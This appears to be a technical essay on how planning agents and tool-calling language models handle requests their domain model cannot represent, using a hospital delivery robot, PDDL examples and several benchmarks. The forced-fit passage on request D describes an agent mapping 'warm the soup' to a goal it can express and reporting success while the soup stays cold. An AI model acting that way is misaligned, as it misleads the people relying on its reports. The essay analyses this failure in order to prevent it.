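# How a planning agent should handle requests its domain model cannot represent

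## What a planning agent's domain model contains and leaves out

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that works out a course of action before anyone carries it out. A planner is a program that takes a goal and descriptions of the available actions and the current situation, then searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the situation to the goal. It searches without observing the world, using only what is in its domain model, a formal description made up of object types, predicates (properties and relations, such as at(tray1, kitchen) for "tray1 is in the kitchen") and actions with their preconditions and effects.

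Some agents may act only in ways that their domain model allows. These formally constrained agents include a robot that executes only a planner's output and a program that can reach the outside world only through a fixed list of commands. An engineer can read the model and know everything such an agent might try, but the agent also depends on the quality of the model. Bercher, Sreedharan and Vallati point out in *A Survey on Model Repair in AI Planning* that a planner with a flawed model may return plans that do not work in the real world or miss plans that would. The people who give the agent its tasks have usually never seen the model, so some of them will ask for things the model has no symbol for.

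### A hospital robot in PDDL

One example is a hospital delivery robot with one gripper and a map of a few rooms. Its model has four predicates (at, holding, hand-empty and connected) and three actions (move, pick and place). The full model is below in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A committee created PDDL for a planning competition in 1998, and it is now the standard notation for planning models.

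```
(define (domain hospital)
  (:requirements :strips :typing)
  (:types room locatable - object
          robot item - locatable)
  (:predicates (at ?x - locatable ?r - room)
               (connected ?r1 ?r2 - room)
               (holding ?i - item)
               (hand-empty))
  (:action move
    :parameters (?b - robot ?from ?to - room)
    :precondition (and (at ?b ?from) (connected ?from ?to))
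    :effect (and (at ?b ?to) (not (at ?b ?from))))
  (:action pick
    :parameters (?b - robot ?i - item ?r - room)
    :precondition (and (at ?b ?r) (at ?i ?r) (hand-empty))
    :effect (and (holding ?i) (not (at ?i ?r)) (not (hand-empty))))
  (:action place
    :parameters (?b - robot ?i - item ?r - room)
    :precondition (and (at ?b ?r) (holding ?i))
    :effect (and (at ?i ?r) (hand-empty) (not (holding ?i)))))
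```

*PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998) describes its notation as covering only the "physics" of a domain, meaning which predicates exist, which actions are possible and what those actions do. It leaves out advice on how to find a good plan. A separate file defines the particular problem, with its objects, initial state and goal.

```
(define (problem deliver-tray)
  (:domain hospital)
  (:objects r1 - robot
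            tray1 soup - item
            kitchen corridor room3 room4 - room)
  (:init (at r1 corridor) (at tray1 kitchen) (at soup kitchen)
         (hand-empty)
         (connected kitchen corridor) (connected corridor kitchen)
         (connected corridor room3) (connected room3 corridor)
         (connected corridor room4) (connected room4 corridor))
  (:goal (at tray1 room4)))
```

Replacing the variables with every listed object of the right type (planning researchers call this grounding) turns the two files into a plain list of 31 possible facts and 32 possible actions. Bercher and colleagues give the formal definition for this grounded version. A classical planning domain model is a pair D = (F, A), where F is a finite set of facts and A a finite set of actions. A state s is any subset of F. The facts in s hold, and all the others do not. An action has four parts,

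a = (pre⁺, pre⁻, eff⁺, eff⁻),

which are the facts that must hold beforehand, the facts that must not, the facts the action adds and the facts it deletes. The agent can apply a in s exactly when pre⁺ ⊆ s and pre⁻ ∩ s = ∅, and the result is the successor state

s′ = (s \ eff⁻) ∪ eff⁺.

A planning problem adds an initial state and a goal g, the set of facts to bring about, to the domain model. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state containing every fact in g. Each action must be applicable in the state in which it is taken.

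Suppose the robot has reached the kitchen and picks up tray1. The delete effects are at(tray1, kitchen) and hand-empty, and the only add effect is holding(tray1). The planner copies every other fact unchanged, including the position of the soup and the entire map. The full plan for the goal above has five steps: move to the kitchen, pick up tray1, move to the corridor, move to room 4, place tray1.

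Thirty-one facts allow 2³¹ states, a little over two billion, and most of them are nonsensical, such as a state with the tray in all four rooms at once. Nau (2025), in *Deterministic Representation and Acting*, notes that this does no harm as long as the initial state and the actions make sense, because then no plan ever reaches a nonsensical state. The limitation that matters here is that no state can represent a patient being asleep or the soup being hot, because every state is a subset of F, and F was built from the two files above.

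### Four kinds of completeness

A model like this one relies on four assumptions: unstated facts are false, the listed objects are the only ones that exist, the listed actions are the only ones possible, and each action changes only what its effects specify. Any one of these can fail while the others hold, although it is easy to treat them as a single "closed world" assumption.

The rule about facts is the closed-world assumption proper, under which anything not stated or derivable counts as false. Reiter formulated it for databases in *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977, in print 1978), with an airline's flight records as the example. Someone who finds no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse concludes that the flight does not connect them. Storing only the positive facts saves a lot of space, since the negative ones usually far outnumber them, but Reiter made explicit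 that the convention presumes total knowledge of the domain.

The opposite rule is the open-world assumption, under which anything not stated or derivable counts as unknown. Reiter illustrates the difference with four teachers, a to d, and a table showing that a and b teach student B. If a query asks for the teachers who do not teach B, the closed-world answer is c and d, while the open-world answer is empty because no entry rules anyone out.

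PDDL makes the closed-world assumption by default. The 1998 manual by Ghallab and colleagues specifies that every predicate the initial state does not explicitly make true is false, unless the domain declares a flag named :open-world. Few domains seem to declare it. Planning.wiki, an online PDDL reference, lists the usage of :true-negation, a flag that brings :open-world with it, as "Rare/None". The manual warns that declaring true negation makes the way actions interact with general rules hard to understand. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (Stein, Jain and colleagues, 2026) still defines the initial state of a PDDL problem under the closed-world assumption. This default causes trouble when someone wants to attach outside knowledge. *Automated Planning with Ontologies under Coherence Update Semantics* (Borgwardt, Nhu and Röger, 2025) combines a planner with an ontology,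 a formal vocabulary with general rules such as "a block with another block on top of it is blocked", and identifies the main challenge as reconciling the ontology's open world with the planner's closed one.

The local closed-world assumption is a middle position, in which missing facts count as false only for predicates or regions that someone has declared complete. Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, used it in a planner for a software agent that operated a UNIX computer. The command `ls -a` lists every file in a directory, so after running it the agent can conclude that any file missing from the output is not in that directory. It still doesn't know whether other directories contain files missing from its records. Doherty, Lukaszewicz and Szalas, in *Efficient Reasoning using the Local Closed-World Assumption*, consider an open-world starting point generally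 necessary in realistic robotics. For the hospital robot, a designer could declare `connected` complete, because it comes from an architect's floor plan, and leave `at` open for trays, because nurses move them.

Assuming that unlisted facts are false does not rule out unlisted objects. Reiter (1981), in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, lists a separate "domain closure assumption", that the individuals in the database are all and only the existing ones. Modellers rarely mean this literally. Nau tells students that the object list needs to include only what matters at the current level of abstraction. This is sensible advice, but it means the planner cannot distinguish an object omitted as irrelevant from one that does not exist.

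The domain model also leaves out some things the agent can do. In an example from Nau's slides, a service robot fetches an object from another room. Its action for going to the next room leaves out the door in between, which a lower-level routine opens. A planner that chooses only among going, navigating, taking and putting therefore cannot decide to open a door when that is the whole request, even though the robot's arm can do it.

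The rule about effects is the oldest of the four and goes back to STRIPS, a problem solver for robots at the Stanford Research Institute. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) gave each action an add list and a delete list and assumed that every relation the action did not name stayed the same. This avoided the separate axioms that an earlier system had needed to state everything an action leaves unchanged, a difficulty known as the frame problem. STRIPS did not yet treat absent facts as false. It tested conditions with a theorem prover, and deleting a formula meant only that the program could no longer guarantee it. The definition of a planning model given above combines the STRIPS update with Reiter's reading of absence, so a fact the planner deletes becomes false.

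Planning researchers, Nau among them, know that these assumptions fail in most real environments. Nau adds that the resulting errors are tolerable if they are infrequent and have no severe consequences. In *Deterministic State-Transition Systems*, Ghallab, Nau and colleagues (2025) defend classical models because they are relatively easy to build and use. That seems fair for a factory cell, but households and hospitals are harder cases. For *Integrating Action Knowledge and LLMs for Task Planning and Situation Handling*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked 112 people what might go wrong in twelve dining tasks, such as serving water, and collected 1,085 situations. In one example, the cup that the robot is about to grasp contains a fork, a knife and a spoon. Because the participants were trying to think of obstacles, the number doesn't show how often a robot meets one, but it does make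 it hard to believe that a modeller could list them all beforehand.

### Five requests

Request A is "Take tray1 to room 4". The problem file above already encodes it, and the five-step plan achieves it.

Request B uses the same words, but this time the file lacks the two connected facts that join the corridor to room 4. The planner can search every reachable state and establish that none has tray1 in room 4. This makes B an unsolvable request, meaning that the model can express the goal but contains no plan for it. Room 4 may really be out of reach because the ward is closed for cleaning, or whoever typed in the map may have forgotten a door. Under the closed-world assumption, both cases look the same in the model.

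Request C is "Bring the blue flask". The file lists no flask among its objects, so nobody can write the goal unless the speaker means an object listed under another name. Adding an object flask1 would help only partly, because the model has no predicate for colour and nothing in it would distinguish the blue flask from another one in the same room.

Request D is "Warm the soup". The model includes the soup and lets the robot carry it anywhere on the map, but it has no predicate for being warm and no action that heats anything. If an engineer added only the predicate, D would become unsolvable, like B, because no action would make warm(soup) true. A worse outcome is a forced fit, in which the agent translates the request into the nearest thing the model can express and acts on that. For example, it might choose at(soup, kitchen) as the goal because the stove is in the kitchen. Since the soup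 is already there, the planner would return an empty plan and the agent would report success even though the soup was still cold.

Request E is request A made at night, when the trip would wake a patient. The planner returns the same five steps, and the plan is correct by every definition above. Waking the patient is a side effect, a change the agent causes that is not part of the goal. F contains no fact about anyone being asleep, so the successor-state formula has no such fact to delete. A person who tries to state the goal formally runs into a visible problem with C and D, but not with E.

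C, D and E are out-of-model requests because each involves an object, property, action or effect for which the domain model has no symbol. The model needs new vocabulary to represent them. B is not an out-of-model request, and if it has a remedy, adding one fact in the model's existing vocabulary may be enough.

### Tool-using language models and verifiers

The same applies to agents that don't use PDDL. For a language model that acts through a fixed set of tools, the tool list serves as the action list. The UNIX agent that Golden and colleagues worked with was a forerunner. Its entry for listing a directory contained preconditions (the directory must be readable), effects, and a line that sent the text "ls -a" to the operating system. The agent could only take actions that had an entry of this kind.

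A PDDL planner cannot plan with a symbol that nobody has defined, but nothing built into a language model prevents it from doing so. A language model can discuss warm soup because its vocabulary comes from ordinary text, but if its only tools are move, pick and place, it cannot heat anything. In 2023, Ding and colleagues remarked that planners based on language models frequently produce plans that need objects or tools not present in the scene. The models have improved a lot since then. A better model may be more likely to notice that it cannot heat soup with those three tools, but it would still need another tool to do it.

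Verifiers, programs that check a plan or a proof against a formal specification, cannot detect problems that depend on facts the specification leaves out. Stein and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol write programs meant to solve every problem in a planning domain, together with proofs in Lean, a proof assistant that checks each proof mechanically. They obtained valid proofs for 12 of 13 benchmark domains. The theorems assume the researchers' constraints on what counts as a problem in the domain. Their translation also turns every predicate into a function that returns true or false for any objects, so it cannot return "unknown". A valid proof of this kind for the hospital robot would cover request E, but the patient would still wake up.

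An agent that notices that a request doesn't fit its model can respond in four ways. When asked for the blue flask, it can refuse and say that its inventory contains no flask. It can ask which flask the person means or where it is. It can extend its model with a new object and whatever predicates the object needs. Or it can fall back on a behaviour its designers prepared, such as stopping or handing the errand to a nurse.

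## Deciding whether missing information means false or unknown

Before the hospital robot can choose between refusing, asking, extending its model and falling back, it has to decide what a missing entry means. If it means false, the robot can answer no without checking further, but if it means unknown, no would be a guess, and the robot should look or ask first.

Misreading a missing entry can also trigger an action. Suppose an engineer fits the robot with an ultraviolet lamp and adds an action `disinfect`, which requires that `occupied(room3)` not hold. Under the closed-world assumption, a room with no entry about occupants meets this requirement, so the robot may switch on the lamp in a room that nobody has checked. Treating every missing entry as unknown would prevent this, but then the robot would need an explicit negative entry to rule anything out, and it can't store one for every object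 that is not in the kitchen.

### Recording which information is complete

Golden and colleagues handled this problem by giving their UNIX agent two stores. The first holds individual facts, each marked true or false. The second holds completeness statements, written LCW(Φ) for "local closed world". LCW(Φ) means that every instance of Φ that is true in the world appears in the first store. When the agent runs `ls -a` in the directory /tex and sees paper.tex and proofs.tex, it records those two facts and adds the statement LCW(parent.dir(f, /tex)), where f stands for any file. This statement replaces an infinite number of negative facts, one for each possible file that is not in the directory.

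To answer a question about a single fact, the agent goes through at most three steps:

1. If the fact is in the first store, return the value marked there.
2. Otherwise, if the second store implies that the agent has complete information about this fact, return false.
3. Otherwise, return unknown.

A completeness statement can also combine several conditions. LCW(parent.dir(f, /tex) ∧ length(f, l)) means that the agent knows the length of every file in /tex. An agent may have the full list of files without knowing all their lengths.

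Bacchus and Petrick (1998), in *Modeling an Agent's Incomplete Knowledge during Planning and Execution*, translated such statements into a logic of knowledge. Let C be the set of objects that the agent has recorded as satisfying φ. A completeness statement for φ then amounts to

∀x (x ∉ C → K ¬φ(x)),

where K stands for "the agent knows that". If the hospital robot has recorded tray1 and the soup in the kitchen, and a completeness statement covers at(x, kitchen), it knows of everything else that it is not in the kitchen. This includes objects for which the robot has no name.

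Bacchus and Petrick also separated what an agent knows while planning from what it knows after acting. Before listing a directory, the agent cannot tell which files are there, but it can know that it will find out. They kept this kind of knowledge in a separate database so that a planner could write a plan with branches. The robot might plan to scan the kitchen, pick up the flask if there is one, and otherwise go on to room 3. Golden and colleagues' planner had to run the listing before it could plan with the result, which Bacchus and Petrick considered too inflexible where an action might be irreversible.

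### How actions create and destroy completeness

The agent's own actions can change what it has complete information about. Golden and colleagues distinguish observations, which can only add completeness statements, from actions that change the world, which can add or remove them. Listing a directory adds a statement about its files, and counting the words in a file adds one about its word count, since a file has only one. If the agent deletes every file in /tex, it knows exactly what the directory contains, even if it never looked. If it compresses one file there, it no longer knows that file's length, so the statement that it knows the length of every file in /tex becomes false. The planner derives most of these effects from the ordinary action descriptions, so the engineer doesn't have to write them out by hand.

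When a later step needs complete information, the planner protects that completeness against two threats: information loss, as with the compressed file, and domain growth, in which a new object comes within the scope of the statement. For example, if a file of unknown length is moved into /papers, the agent no longer knows the length of every file there. Moving a file out is harmless because the agent still knows the lengths of those that remain. To fix the problem, the planner can add a step that measures the new file or establish that the file is outside the statement's scope, for example because the statement covers only PostScript files and the new one is of another type.

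When neither repair is available, the agent has to drop the whole statement, and can lose a lot of knowledge because it is unsure about one object. Babaian and Schmolze criticise the method for this in *Efficient Open World Reasoning for Planning*. Suppose a robot knows every fragile item in box B and then puts a cup in the box without knowing whether the cup is fragile. It no longer knows all the fragile items in B, so it also loses the knowledge that thousands of other things it had ruled out are not in the box. Babaian and Schmolze's notation avoids this by allowing exceptions. A robot told that no box contains fragile goods, except possibly one marked FragileStuff, can add a newly arrived box of unknown contents as a second exception and keep everything else. They proved that their inference procedure is complete and, under restrictions on the form of the statements, runs in polynomial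 time. The original method is incomplete, so it can miss conclusions that follow from what the agent knows.

Neither version handles changes that other people make without the agent noticing. Golden and colleagues assume in their theory that no such changes happen, although the UNIX agent attached expiry times to its beliefs, including those about completeness. A hospital robot would need something similar, because a scan of the kitchen may stay accurate for a few minutes at lunchtime and for hours at night.

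Golden and colleagues developed completeness reasoning mainly to save work. An agent with complete information about a goal doesn't need to look again, so the planner can discard every observation it was considering for that goal. In 1994, they tested the agent with and without this reasoning on two sets of file searches and moves.

| Problem set | Completeness reasoning | Plans examined | Steps executed | CPU seconds | Problems not finished |
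|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 problems, 13 solvable | with | 420 | 55 | 109 | 0 |
| 22 problems, 13 solvable | without | 3,707 | 724 | 966 | 8 |
| 14 problems, all solvable | with | 373 | 55 | 94 | 0 |
| 14 problems, all solvable | without | 1,002 | 140 | 160 | 1 |

The times were measured on a Sun SPARC-10 workstation, so only the relative differences are still useful. Completeness reasoning cut the time by about 40% in the set where every problem had a solution and by almost 90% in the set where nine of the 22 had none, even though a limit of 100 seconds per problem cut the slower runs short. An agent with completeness statements can tell when it has looked everywhere and report that something isn't there, instead of continuing to search for it.

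### Request C after a full scan of the kitchen

In request C, someone asks the hospital robot for a blue flask, and the inventory contains no flask. Assume an engineer has since added the predicates flask and blue, and the robot's camera can recognise both. The robot drives to the kitchen, scans all of it and finds a tray and a bowl of soup.

The robot can now add the statement LCW(at(x, kitchen) ∧ flask(x)). If asked whether there is a flask in the kitchen, it finds no matching fact but does find the completeness statement, so it correctly answers no. If asked about room 4, it finds neither a matching fact nor a completeness statement, so it must answer that it doesn't know. To conclude that no flask exists anywhere, it would need LCW(flask(x)), which a scan of the kitchen alone can't justify. Scanning all four rooms wouldn't fully justify it either, because the map may leave out a storeroom,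 or a nurse may carry the flask from room 4 into the kitchen after the robot has scanned the kitchen but before it reaches room 4.

Some formal systems make it too easy to conclude that no object of a given kind exists. Doherty and colleagues build Reiter's domain closure assumption, that only the listed objects exist, into their definition of local closed-world reasoning. Under this assumption, a robot that has checked that none of its listed objects is a flask can infer that there are no flasks at all. Babaian and Schmolze designed their notation for settings where nobody can list all the objects, which is the more realistic assumption in a hospital.

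The scan may also have gaps. In one of Doherty and colleagues' examples, a drone's camera watches a region, and the drone may assume it has seen every moving vehicle there except grey ones. A query about a grey car still returns "unknown", even though the car is in view. A robot whose camera has trouble with clear glass could use the same kind of exception. If it scanned the kitchen and detected no flasks, it could conclude that no blue plastic flask was there, but the presence of a clear glass one would remain unknown.

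Off and Zhang, in *Open-Ended Domain Model for Continual Forward Search HTN Planning*, have the planner work out which missing facts would matter. Their robot's model is open by default, and engineers can close individual predicates. In their example, the robot's model records that Bob's mug is in the kitchen but has no information about colours. If someone wants a red mug, a closed-world reasoner can report only that it cannot derive one. Their model returns two ways in which a red mug might exist: Bob's mug may be red, or there may be another mug that the robot has never recorded. Checking the colour of a known object usually takes much less effort than searching a building for an unknown one, so it helps to list the two possibilities separately.

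With the same model, the robot can also rule things out without a scan. If an engineer states that an object is in at most one room at a time, and the robot knows that Bob's mug is in the kitchen, it can infer that the mug is not in the office. If a nurse tells the hospital robot that the blue flask is in room 3, the robot can stop searching the other rooms for that flask, but it can't conclude that those rooms contain no other flask.

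### ClosureBench and language models

Many language-model agents read records as text and have to decide for themselves whether a missing fact is false or unknown. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tests whether models can do this correctly when the prompt states the rule. Its 320 scenarios cover eight areas, including hospital access and robot operations. Each scenario is presented with the same facts and question under an open-world, a closed-world and a local closed-world rule, which makes 960 instances.

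In one scenario, a software service may go into production if it has passed its unit tests and has deployment approval. Service F has passed its unit tests, but the record contains nothing about approval. The correct answer to whether Service F may go into production is "unknown" under the open-world rule and "false" under the closed-world rule. It is also "false" under the local rule, because the prompt lists permission to deploy among the complete predicates.

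The rule affects the answer in 192 of the scenarios. The other 128 are controls, in which the stated facts determine the answer under any rule. A program that always treats missing information the same way would get 70% of the instances right, so overall accuracy is a poor measure. Belardinelli and colleagues therefore also counted how many of the 192 scenarios a model answered correctly in all three versions. In a variant called Ask/Act, the models had to approve a request, deny it or ask for more information. The figures below are percentages, averaged over three runs.

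| Model | Overall accuracy | Rule-dependent scenarios with all three versions correct | Accuracy where the local rule makes absence false | Asked when it should have denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.86 | 99.31 | 99.65 | 0.00 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.59 | 78.47 | 56.95 | 23.38 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.61 | 77.43 | 62.15 | 21.76 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.31 | 68.75 | 49.65 | 21.07 |
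| Mistral Small 2603 | 80.38 | 27.60 | 31.60 | 39.00 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.18 | 18.23 | 4.51 | 45.60 |

Mistral Medium got about 42 of the 960 instances wrong per run, and about 41 of those were among the 96 in which the local rule makes a missing fact false. It often answered "unknown" in these, although the prompt explained that a complete predicate needs no explicit negative fact. In Ask/Act, five of the six models asked for more information in over 20% of the cases where the record already justified a denial. Llama 4 Maverick's near-perfect score makes it unlikely that unclear questions caused the mistakes.

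Two further variants are closer to what an agent meets in practice. One, SourceScope, divides the evidence between a source that is complete for certain predicates and one that is only partial. Some models also made the opposite mistake on this variant. DeepSeek V4 Flash treated absence from the partial source as false in 29.70% of the relevant cases, the error that would lead an agent to switch on the ultraviolet lamp. DeepSeek V4 Pro never did this, but in 14.47% of cases it failed to conclude "false" when the complete source justified it.

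ClosureShift consists of 100 three-turn dialogues in which the list of complete predicates starts empty, then covers everything, then shrinks. The models almost always revised their answers correctly when the list expanded. Several made mistakes when the list shrank but still included the predicate in question, so the answer should have stayed "false". Llama 4 Scout went back to "unknown" in 97.33% of these cases and Mistral Medium in 33.33%. A robot with this fault might scan two rooms, be told that one scan had expired, and stop relying on the other too.

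These percentages can't predict how often a deployed agent will ask an unnecessary question. Belardinelli and colleagues generated the scenarios from templates, and no model executed a tool. They tested six model configurations, none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The prompts also specified which records were complete, which is the hardest part to determine in a real hospital.

Once that is known, applying the rule takes very little code. A program produces the benchmark's correct answers by deriving what it can from the facts and then following steps much like the three in Golden and colleagues' agent. A designer whose agent already keeps formal records could therefore let a program decide between "false" and "unknown" and use the language model to explain the result.

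### Requests that no permission rule mentions

A similar choice arises in permission systems when someone requests an action that no rule covers. A default-deny system treats its list of permitted actions as complete, so it refuses the request, while a default-permit system treats its list of forbidden actions as complete and allows it.

Cedar, a language for writing authorization policies, denies requests by default. It allows a request only if some permit policy matches and no forbid policy does. Cedar returns each decision with a list of the policies that determined it. After a denial, the list contains the forbid policies that matched, or is empty if no policy matched. The decision is "Deny" in both cases, so a program needs the list to distinguish a prohibition from a gap in the rules. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, uses Cedar to control which tools an AI agent may call, and policy conditions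 can refer to a call's parameters. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, developers must write permit policies for the actions they want to allow.

Another option is to report the gap as a separate decision, distinct from yes or no. The standards body OASIS published *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), a standard for expressing access rules, and has since drafted version 4.0. The draft lists four possible decisions: Permit, Deny, Indeterminate and NotApplicable. NotApplicable means that no rule covers the request. Indeterminate means that the evaluation did not reach a result, for example because of an error. Administrators who want only yes or no can use methods included in the edition of XACML 3.0 from ITU (2013), the United Nations telecommunications agency. Its deny-unless-permit method turns both of these outcomes into Deny,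 while permit-unless-deny turns them into Permit.

Suppose the hospital's rules permit the robot to carry meals and linen and forbid it from entering room 3 during an isolation period. A nurse asks it to take a blood sample to room 4, and no rule mentions blood samples. Under default-deny, the robot refuses, and the sample stays where it is until the nurse carries it or an administrator writes a new rule. The nurse will notice the refusal at once and can complain. If such refusals happen often, the administrator may lose patience and permit the robot to carry anything.

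Under default-permit, the sample leaves immediately, but so would a box of morphine if someone asked for one. People may not notice this mistake until the box is missing. Default-deny seems clearly better for things that are dangerous or hard to get back, since a refusal can usually be reversed.

With a NotApplicable answer, the robot can hold the request and call someone with the authority to decide. This takes up that person's time, and at three in the morning the call may go unanswered. The robot must then either take the sample or leave it, so its designers need a second default for that case.

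The robot's PDDL model is already default-deny for actions nobody has listed and default-permit for effects nobody has described, such as waking the patient in request E.

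## Recognising a request that does not fit the model

The rules for missing facts apply to formal queries such as at(x, kitchen) ∧ flask(x), but nurses make requests to the hospital robot in ordinary sentences. A program, now often a language model, has to translate each sentence into a goal before the planner can start. During translation, the agent can notice that a sentence mentions something the domain model has no symbol for. But the program may instead produce a goal that means something else, which hides the problem.

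### From a sentence to a plan in five steps

An agent can check for a misfit in this order:

1. Translate the request into a formal goal.
2. Look up every content word of the request (nouns, verbs, adjectives, numbers) in the model's vocabulary. Each one must correspond to an object, type, predicate or action.
3. Check that every predicate in the goal has the right number of arguments, each of the right type.
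4. Turn the goal back into plain words and compare it with the request, to make sure that nothing dropped out.
5. Run the planner.

An agent needs both the word lookup and the back-translation, although they catch some of the same problems. Suppose a nurse says "Take tray1 and the soup to room 4" and the translator writes only at(tray1, room4). Every word passes the lookup because the model has a symbol for the soup. The agent can detect the omission only by translating the goal back into English, which gives "tray1 should be in room 4".

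The type check catches goals like `at(soup, tray1)`, which a translator might write for "Put the soup on the tray". The model has all three symbols, but `at` needs a room as its second argument. The check also catches "Take tray1", which gives no destination and so leaves `at` one argument short. That request fits the model but lacks a detail. An ordinary program can run this check without a language model. *SymDiag* (2026), a system for checking language models' step-by-step reasoning, tests argument counts, types and leftover variables this way before it calls a solver.

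The table shows what happens to the five requests from the hospital example. Request D appears twice because its outcome depends on how strict the word lookup is.

| Request | Word lookup | Types | Back-translation | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: take tray1 to room 4 | passes | passes | matches | five-step plan |
| B: the same, with the link to room 4 missing | passes | passes | matches | no plan |
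| C: bring the blue flask | fails on "blue" and "flask" | | | does not run |
| D: warm the soup | fails on "warm" | | | does not run |
| D, with a loose lookup | passes | passes | "the soup should be in the kitchen" | empty plan, if it runs |
| E: request A at night | passes | passes | matches | the same five-step plan |

In request B, the planner does the detecting. It has only 45 reachable states to search.

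In request D, a language model doing the lookup might match "warm" to "kitchen", which is the forced fit described earlier. The goal at(soup, kitchen) then passes the type check too. A nurse who reads "the soup should be in the kitchen" would see the mistake at once. The plan is also empty, and since people rarely ask for something that is already the case, an agent could treat an empty plan as a reason to recheck the translation.

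The procedure does not catch request E. The vocabulary tests compare the request with the model, and neither includes the sleeping patient. A stricter lookup wouldn't help, because the request contains no word that it would flag.

### Three different failures

The result "no plan exists in the model" applies to a goal that can be expressed in the model, as in request B. It is only as reliable as the model, so the planner may have found no plan because the model is missing a door.

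An agent that cannot write the goal, as in C and D, has found a limit of its model's vocabulary. The planner has not run, so the agent does not know whether the goal is possible. The robot can correctly report that it has no action for heating, but it has no grounds for reporting that nobody can heat the soup.

A wrongly written goal is harder to spot because it can look like success, as the forced fit in D does, or like an unsolvable request. For example, a careless translator might turn the request "Bring tray1 to room 3, then to room 4" into at(tray1, room3) ∧ at(tray1, room4). A classical goal describes only the final state, and the tray can't end up in two rooms, so the planner would correctly find no plan. Yet the robot could easily make both stops if it treated them as two goals in succession. An agent should therefore recheck its translation before it tells anyone that a request is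 unsolvable.

### Translation as the weak point

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing what language-model agents do. It identifies translating ordinary language into formulas as the bottleneck. Language models write formulas with valid syntax more than 90% of the time, but the formulas often don't express what the person meant. A verifier can then check a plan against the wrong formula and find no violation, which the review calls false assurance.

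The PDDL figures here come from a single benchmark, *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), in which language models wrote a PDDL problem file from a domain file and a task description. The tasks involved stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. Of the files that GPT-4o wrote without extra training, 96.1% obeyed PDDL's syntax and 94.4% had a plan, but only 24.8% described the right task. About three in four of the files that a planner could solve were therefore wrong. The best model, a version of Google's Gemma 2 27B trained to write these files, described the right task in 34.2% of them.

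Measuring this was difficult because one goal can have many correct descriptions. For example, a file describing a tower of three blocks can leave out that the top block has nothing on it, since that follows from the other facts. Zuo and colleagues wrote an algorithm that adds every fact that must hold once the goal is reached, turns the file into a graph of objects and relations, and tests whether it has the same structure as the correct file's graph. Earlier evaluations often checked only whether a planner could solve the generated file, a test that a file for a different task could also pass.

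The 24.8% needs some qualification. Many errors arose because the models declared object types that the given domain file did not use, apparently from habit, since published versions of these domains often use them. Accuracy rose a lot when the researchers ignored these declarations, so many of the files counted as wrong otherwise described the right task. The models are also old, and current ones would very likely do much better. Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main claims the lowest grade of certainty.

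The benchmark was easier than a hospital in one respect, because every task in it had a correct translation and the models never had to recognise a request that had none. However good translators become, finding a plan shows only that the written goal is achievable.

A second, independent reading of a request can help the agent recognise that the request does not fit its model. *SymDiag* produces a formal translation and a critical restatement of each reasoning step, then flags the step if the two imply incompatible things. Both readings can still contain the same mistake, particularly if the same language model produces them.

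### A checker that reports what it could not translate

One commercial service makes some of these distinctions explicit. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) announced its general release in August. The service checks a chatbot's answers against a company's rules, such as who qualifies for parental leave. It does no planning, but it has the same translation problem.

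The rules form a policy, which contains a fixed list of variables and logical statements about them. As AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* explains, the service works in two steps. Several language models independently translate the question and answer into the policy's variables, and a solver then checks the result against the rules. For example, someone writes that they work full-time, have been there for 18 months and want parental leave, and the chatbot replies that they are eligible. The translation is

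isFullTime = true, tenureMonths = 18, eligibleForParentalLeave = true.

The solver confirms that this follows from a rule granting leave to full-time employees after more than 12 months. AWS describes the solver's step as mathematically sound if the translation is correct, and tells developers to suspect the translation first when a result looks wrong.

Several of the possible results correspond to failures the hospital robot needs to tell apart. INVALID means the answer contradicts the rules. TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS means too few of the language models agreed on a translation to meet the threshold set by the developer. NO_TRANSLATIONS means some or all of the text has no counterpart in the policy's variables. AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* gives the example of a question about the weather tested against a policy on employee benefits.

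NO_TRANSLATIONS can appear alongside other results. AWS's *AutomatedReasoningCheckTranslation* page lists two fields that point to passages of the original text the service could not fully translate, one for the assumptions and one for the claims. These fields implement the check for dropped words. For the hospital robot, such a field would point to "warm".

Amazon Bedrock's Automated Reasoning checks can approve a claim even when the policy cannot represent an important part of it. For example, a policy may have a variable for whether a student has a doctor's note but none for whether the note is genuine. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* warns that if a student claims the right to hand in homework late because of a fake note, the service may return VALID. The service will probably list the fake note as untranslated, but AWS does not promise this.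 If every language model leaves out the word "fake", their translations agree and the confidence score is high.

The developer's program also has to read the warning, because the service returns findings but doesn't block anything. Its summary reports the most severe finding, but the documented order of severity doesn't include NO_TRANSLATIONS, so a program that reads only the summary could miss that warning.

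AWS advises developers to add OTHER or NONE to a variable's fixed list of values if the real value may not be on the list. This advice applies directly to forced fit. A translator that must choose between TRAY and SOUP has no correct option for a flask. Adding OTHER lets it at least record that the item is something else.

### Forced fit in tool-calling models

A language model with a fixed set of tools forces a fit when it calls a tool that does something other than what the person asked. In *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trace many such calls to details in the request that match the tool's parameters. In their example, someone asks whether a Spider-Man game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation Store, but the only tool checks Nintendo Switch games. The tool takes a title and a region, and the request supplies both, so the model calls it even though the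 answer will be about the wrong console.

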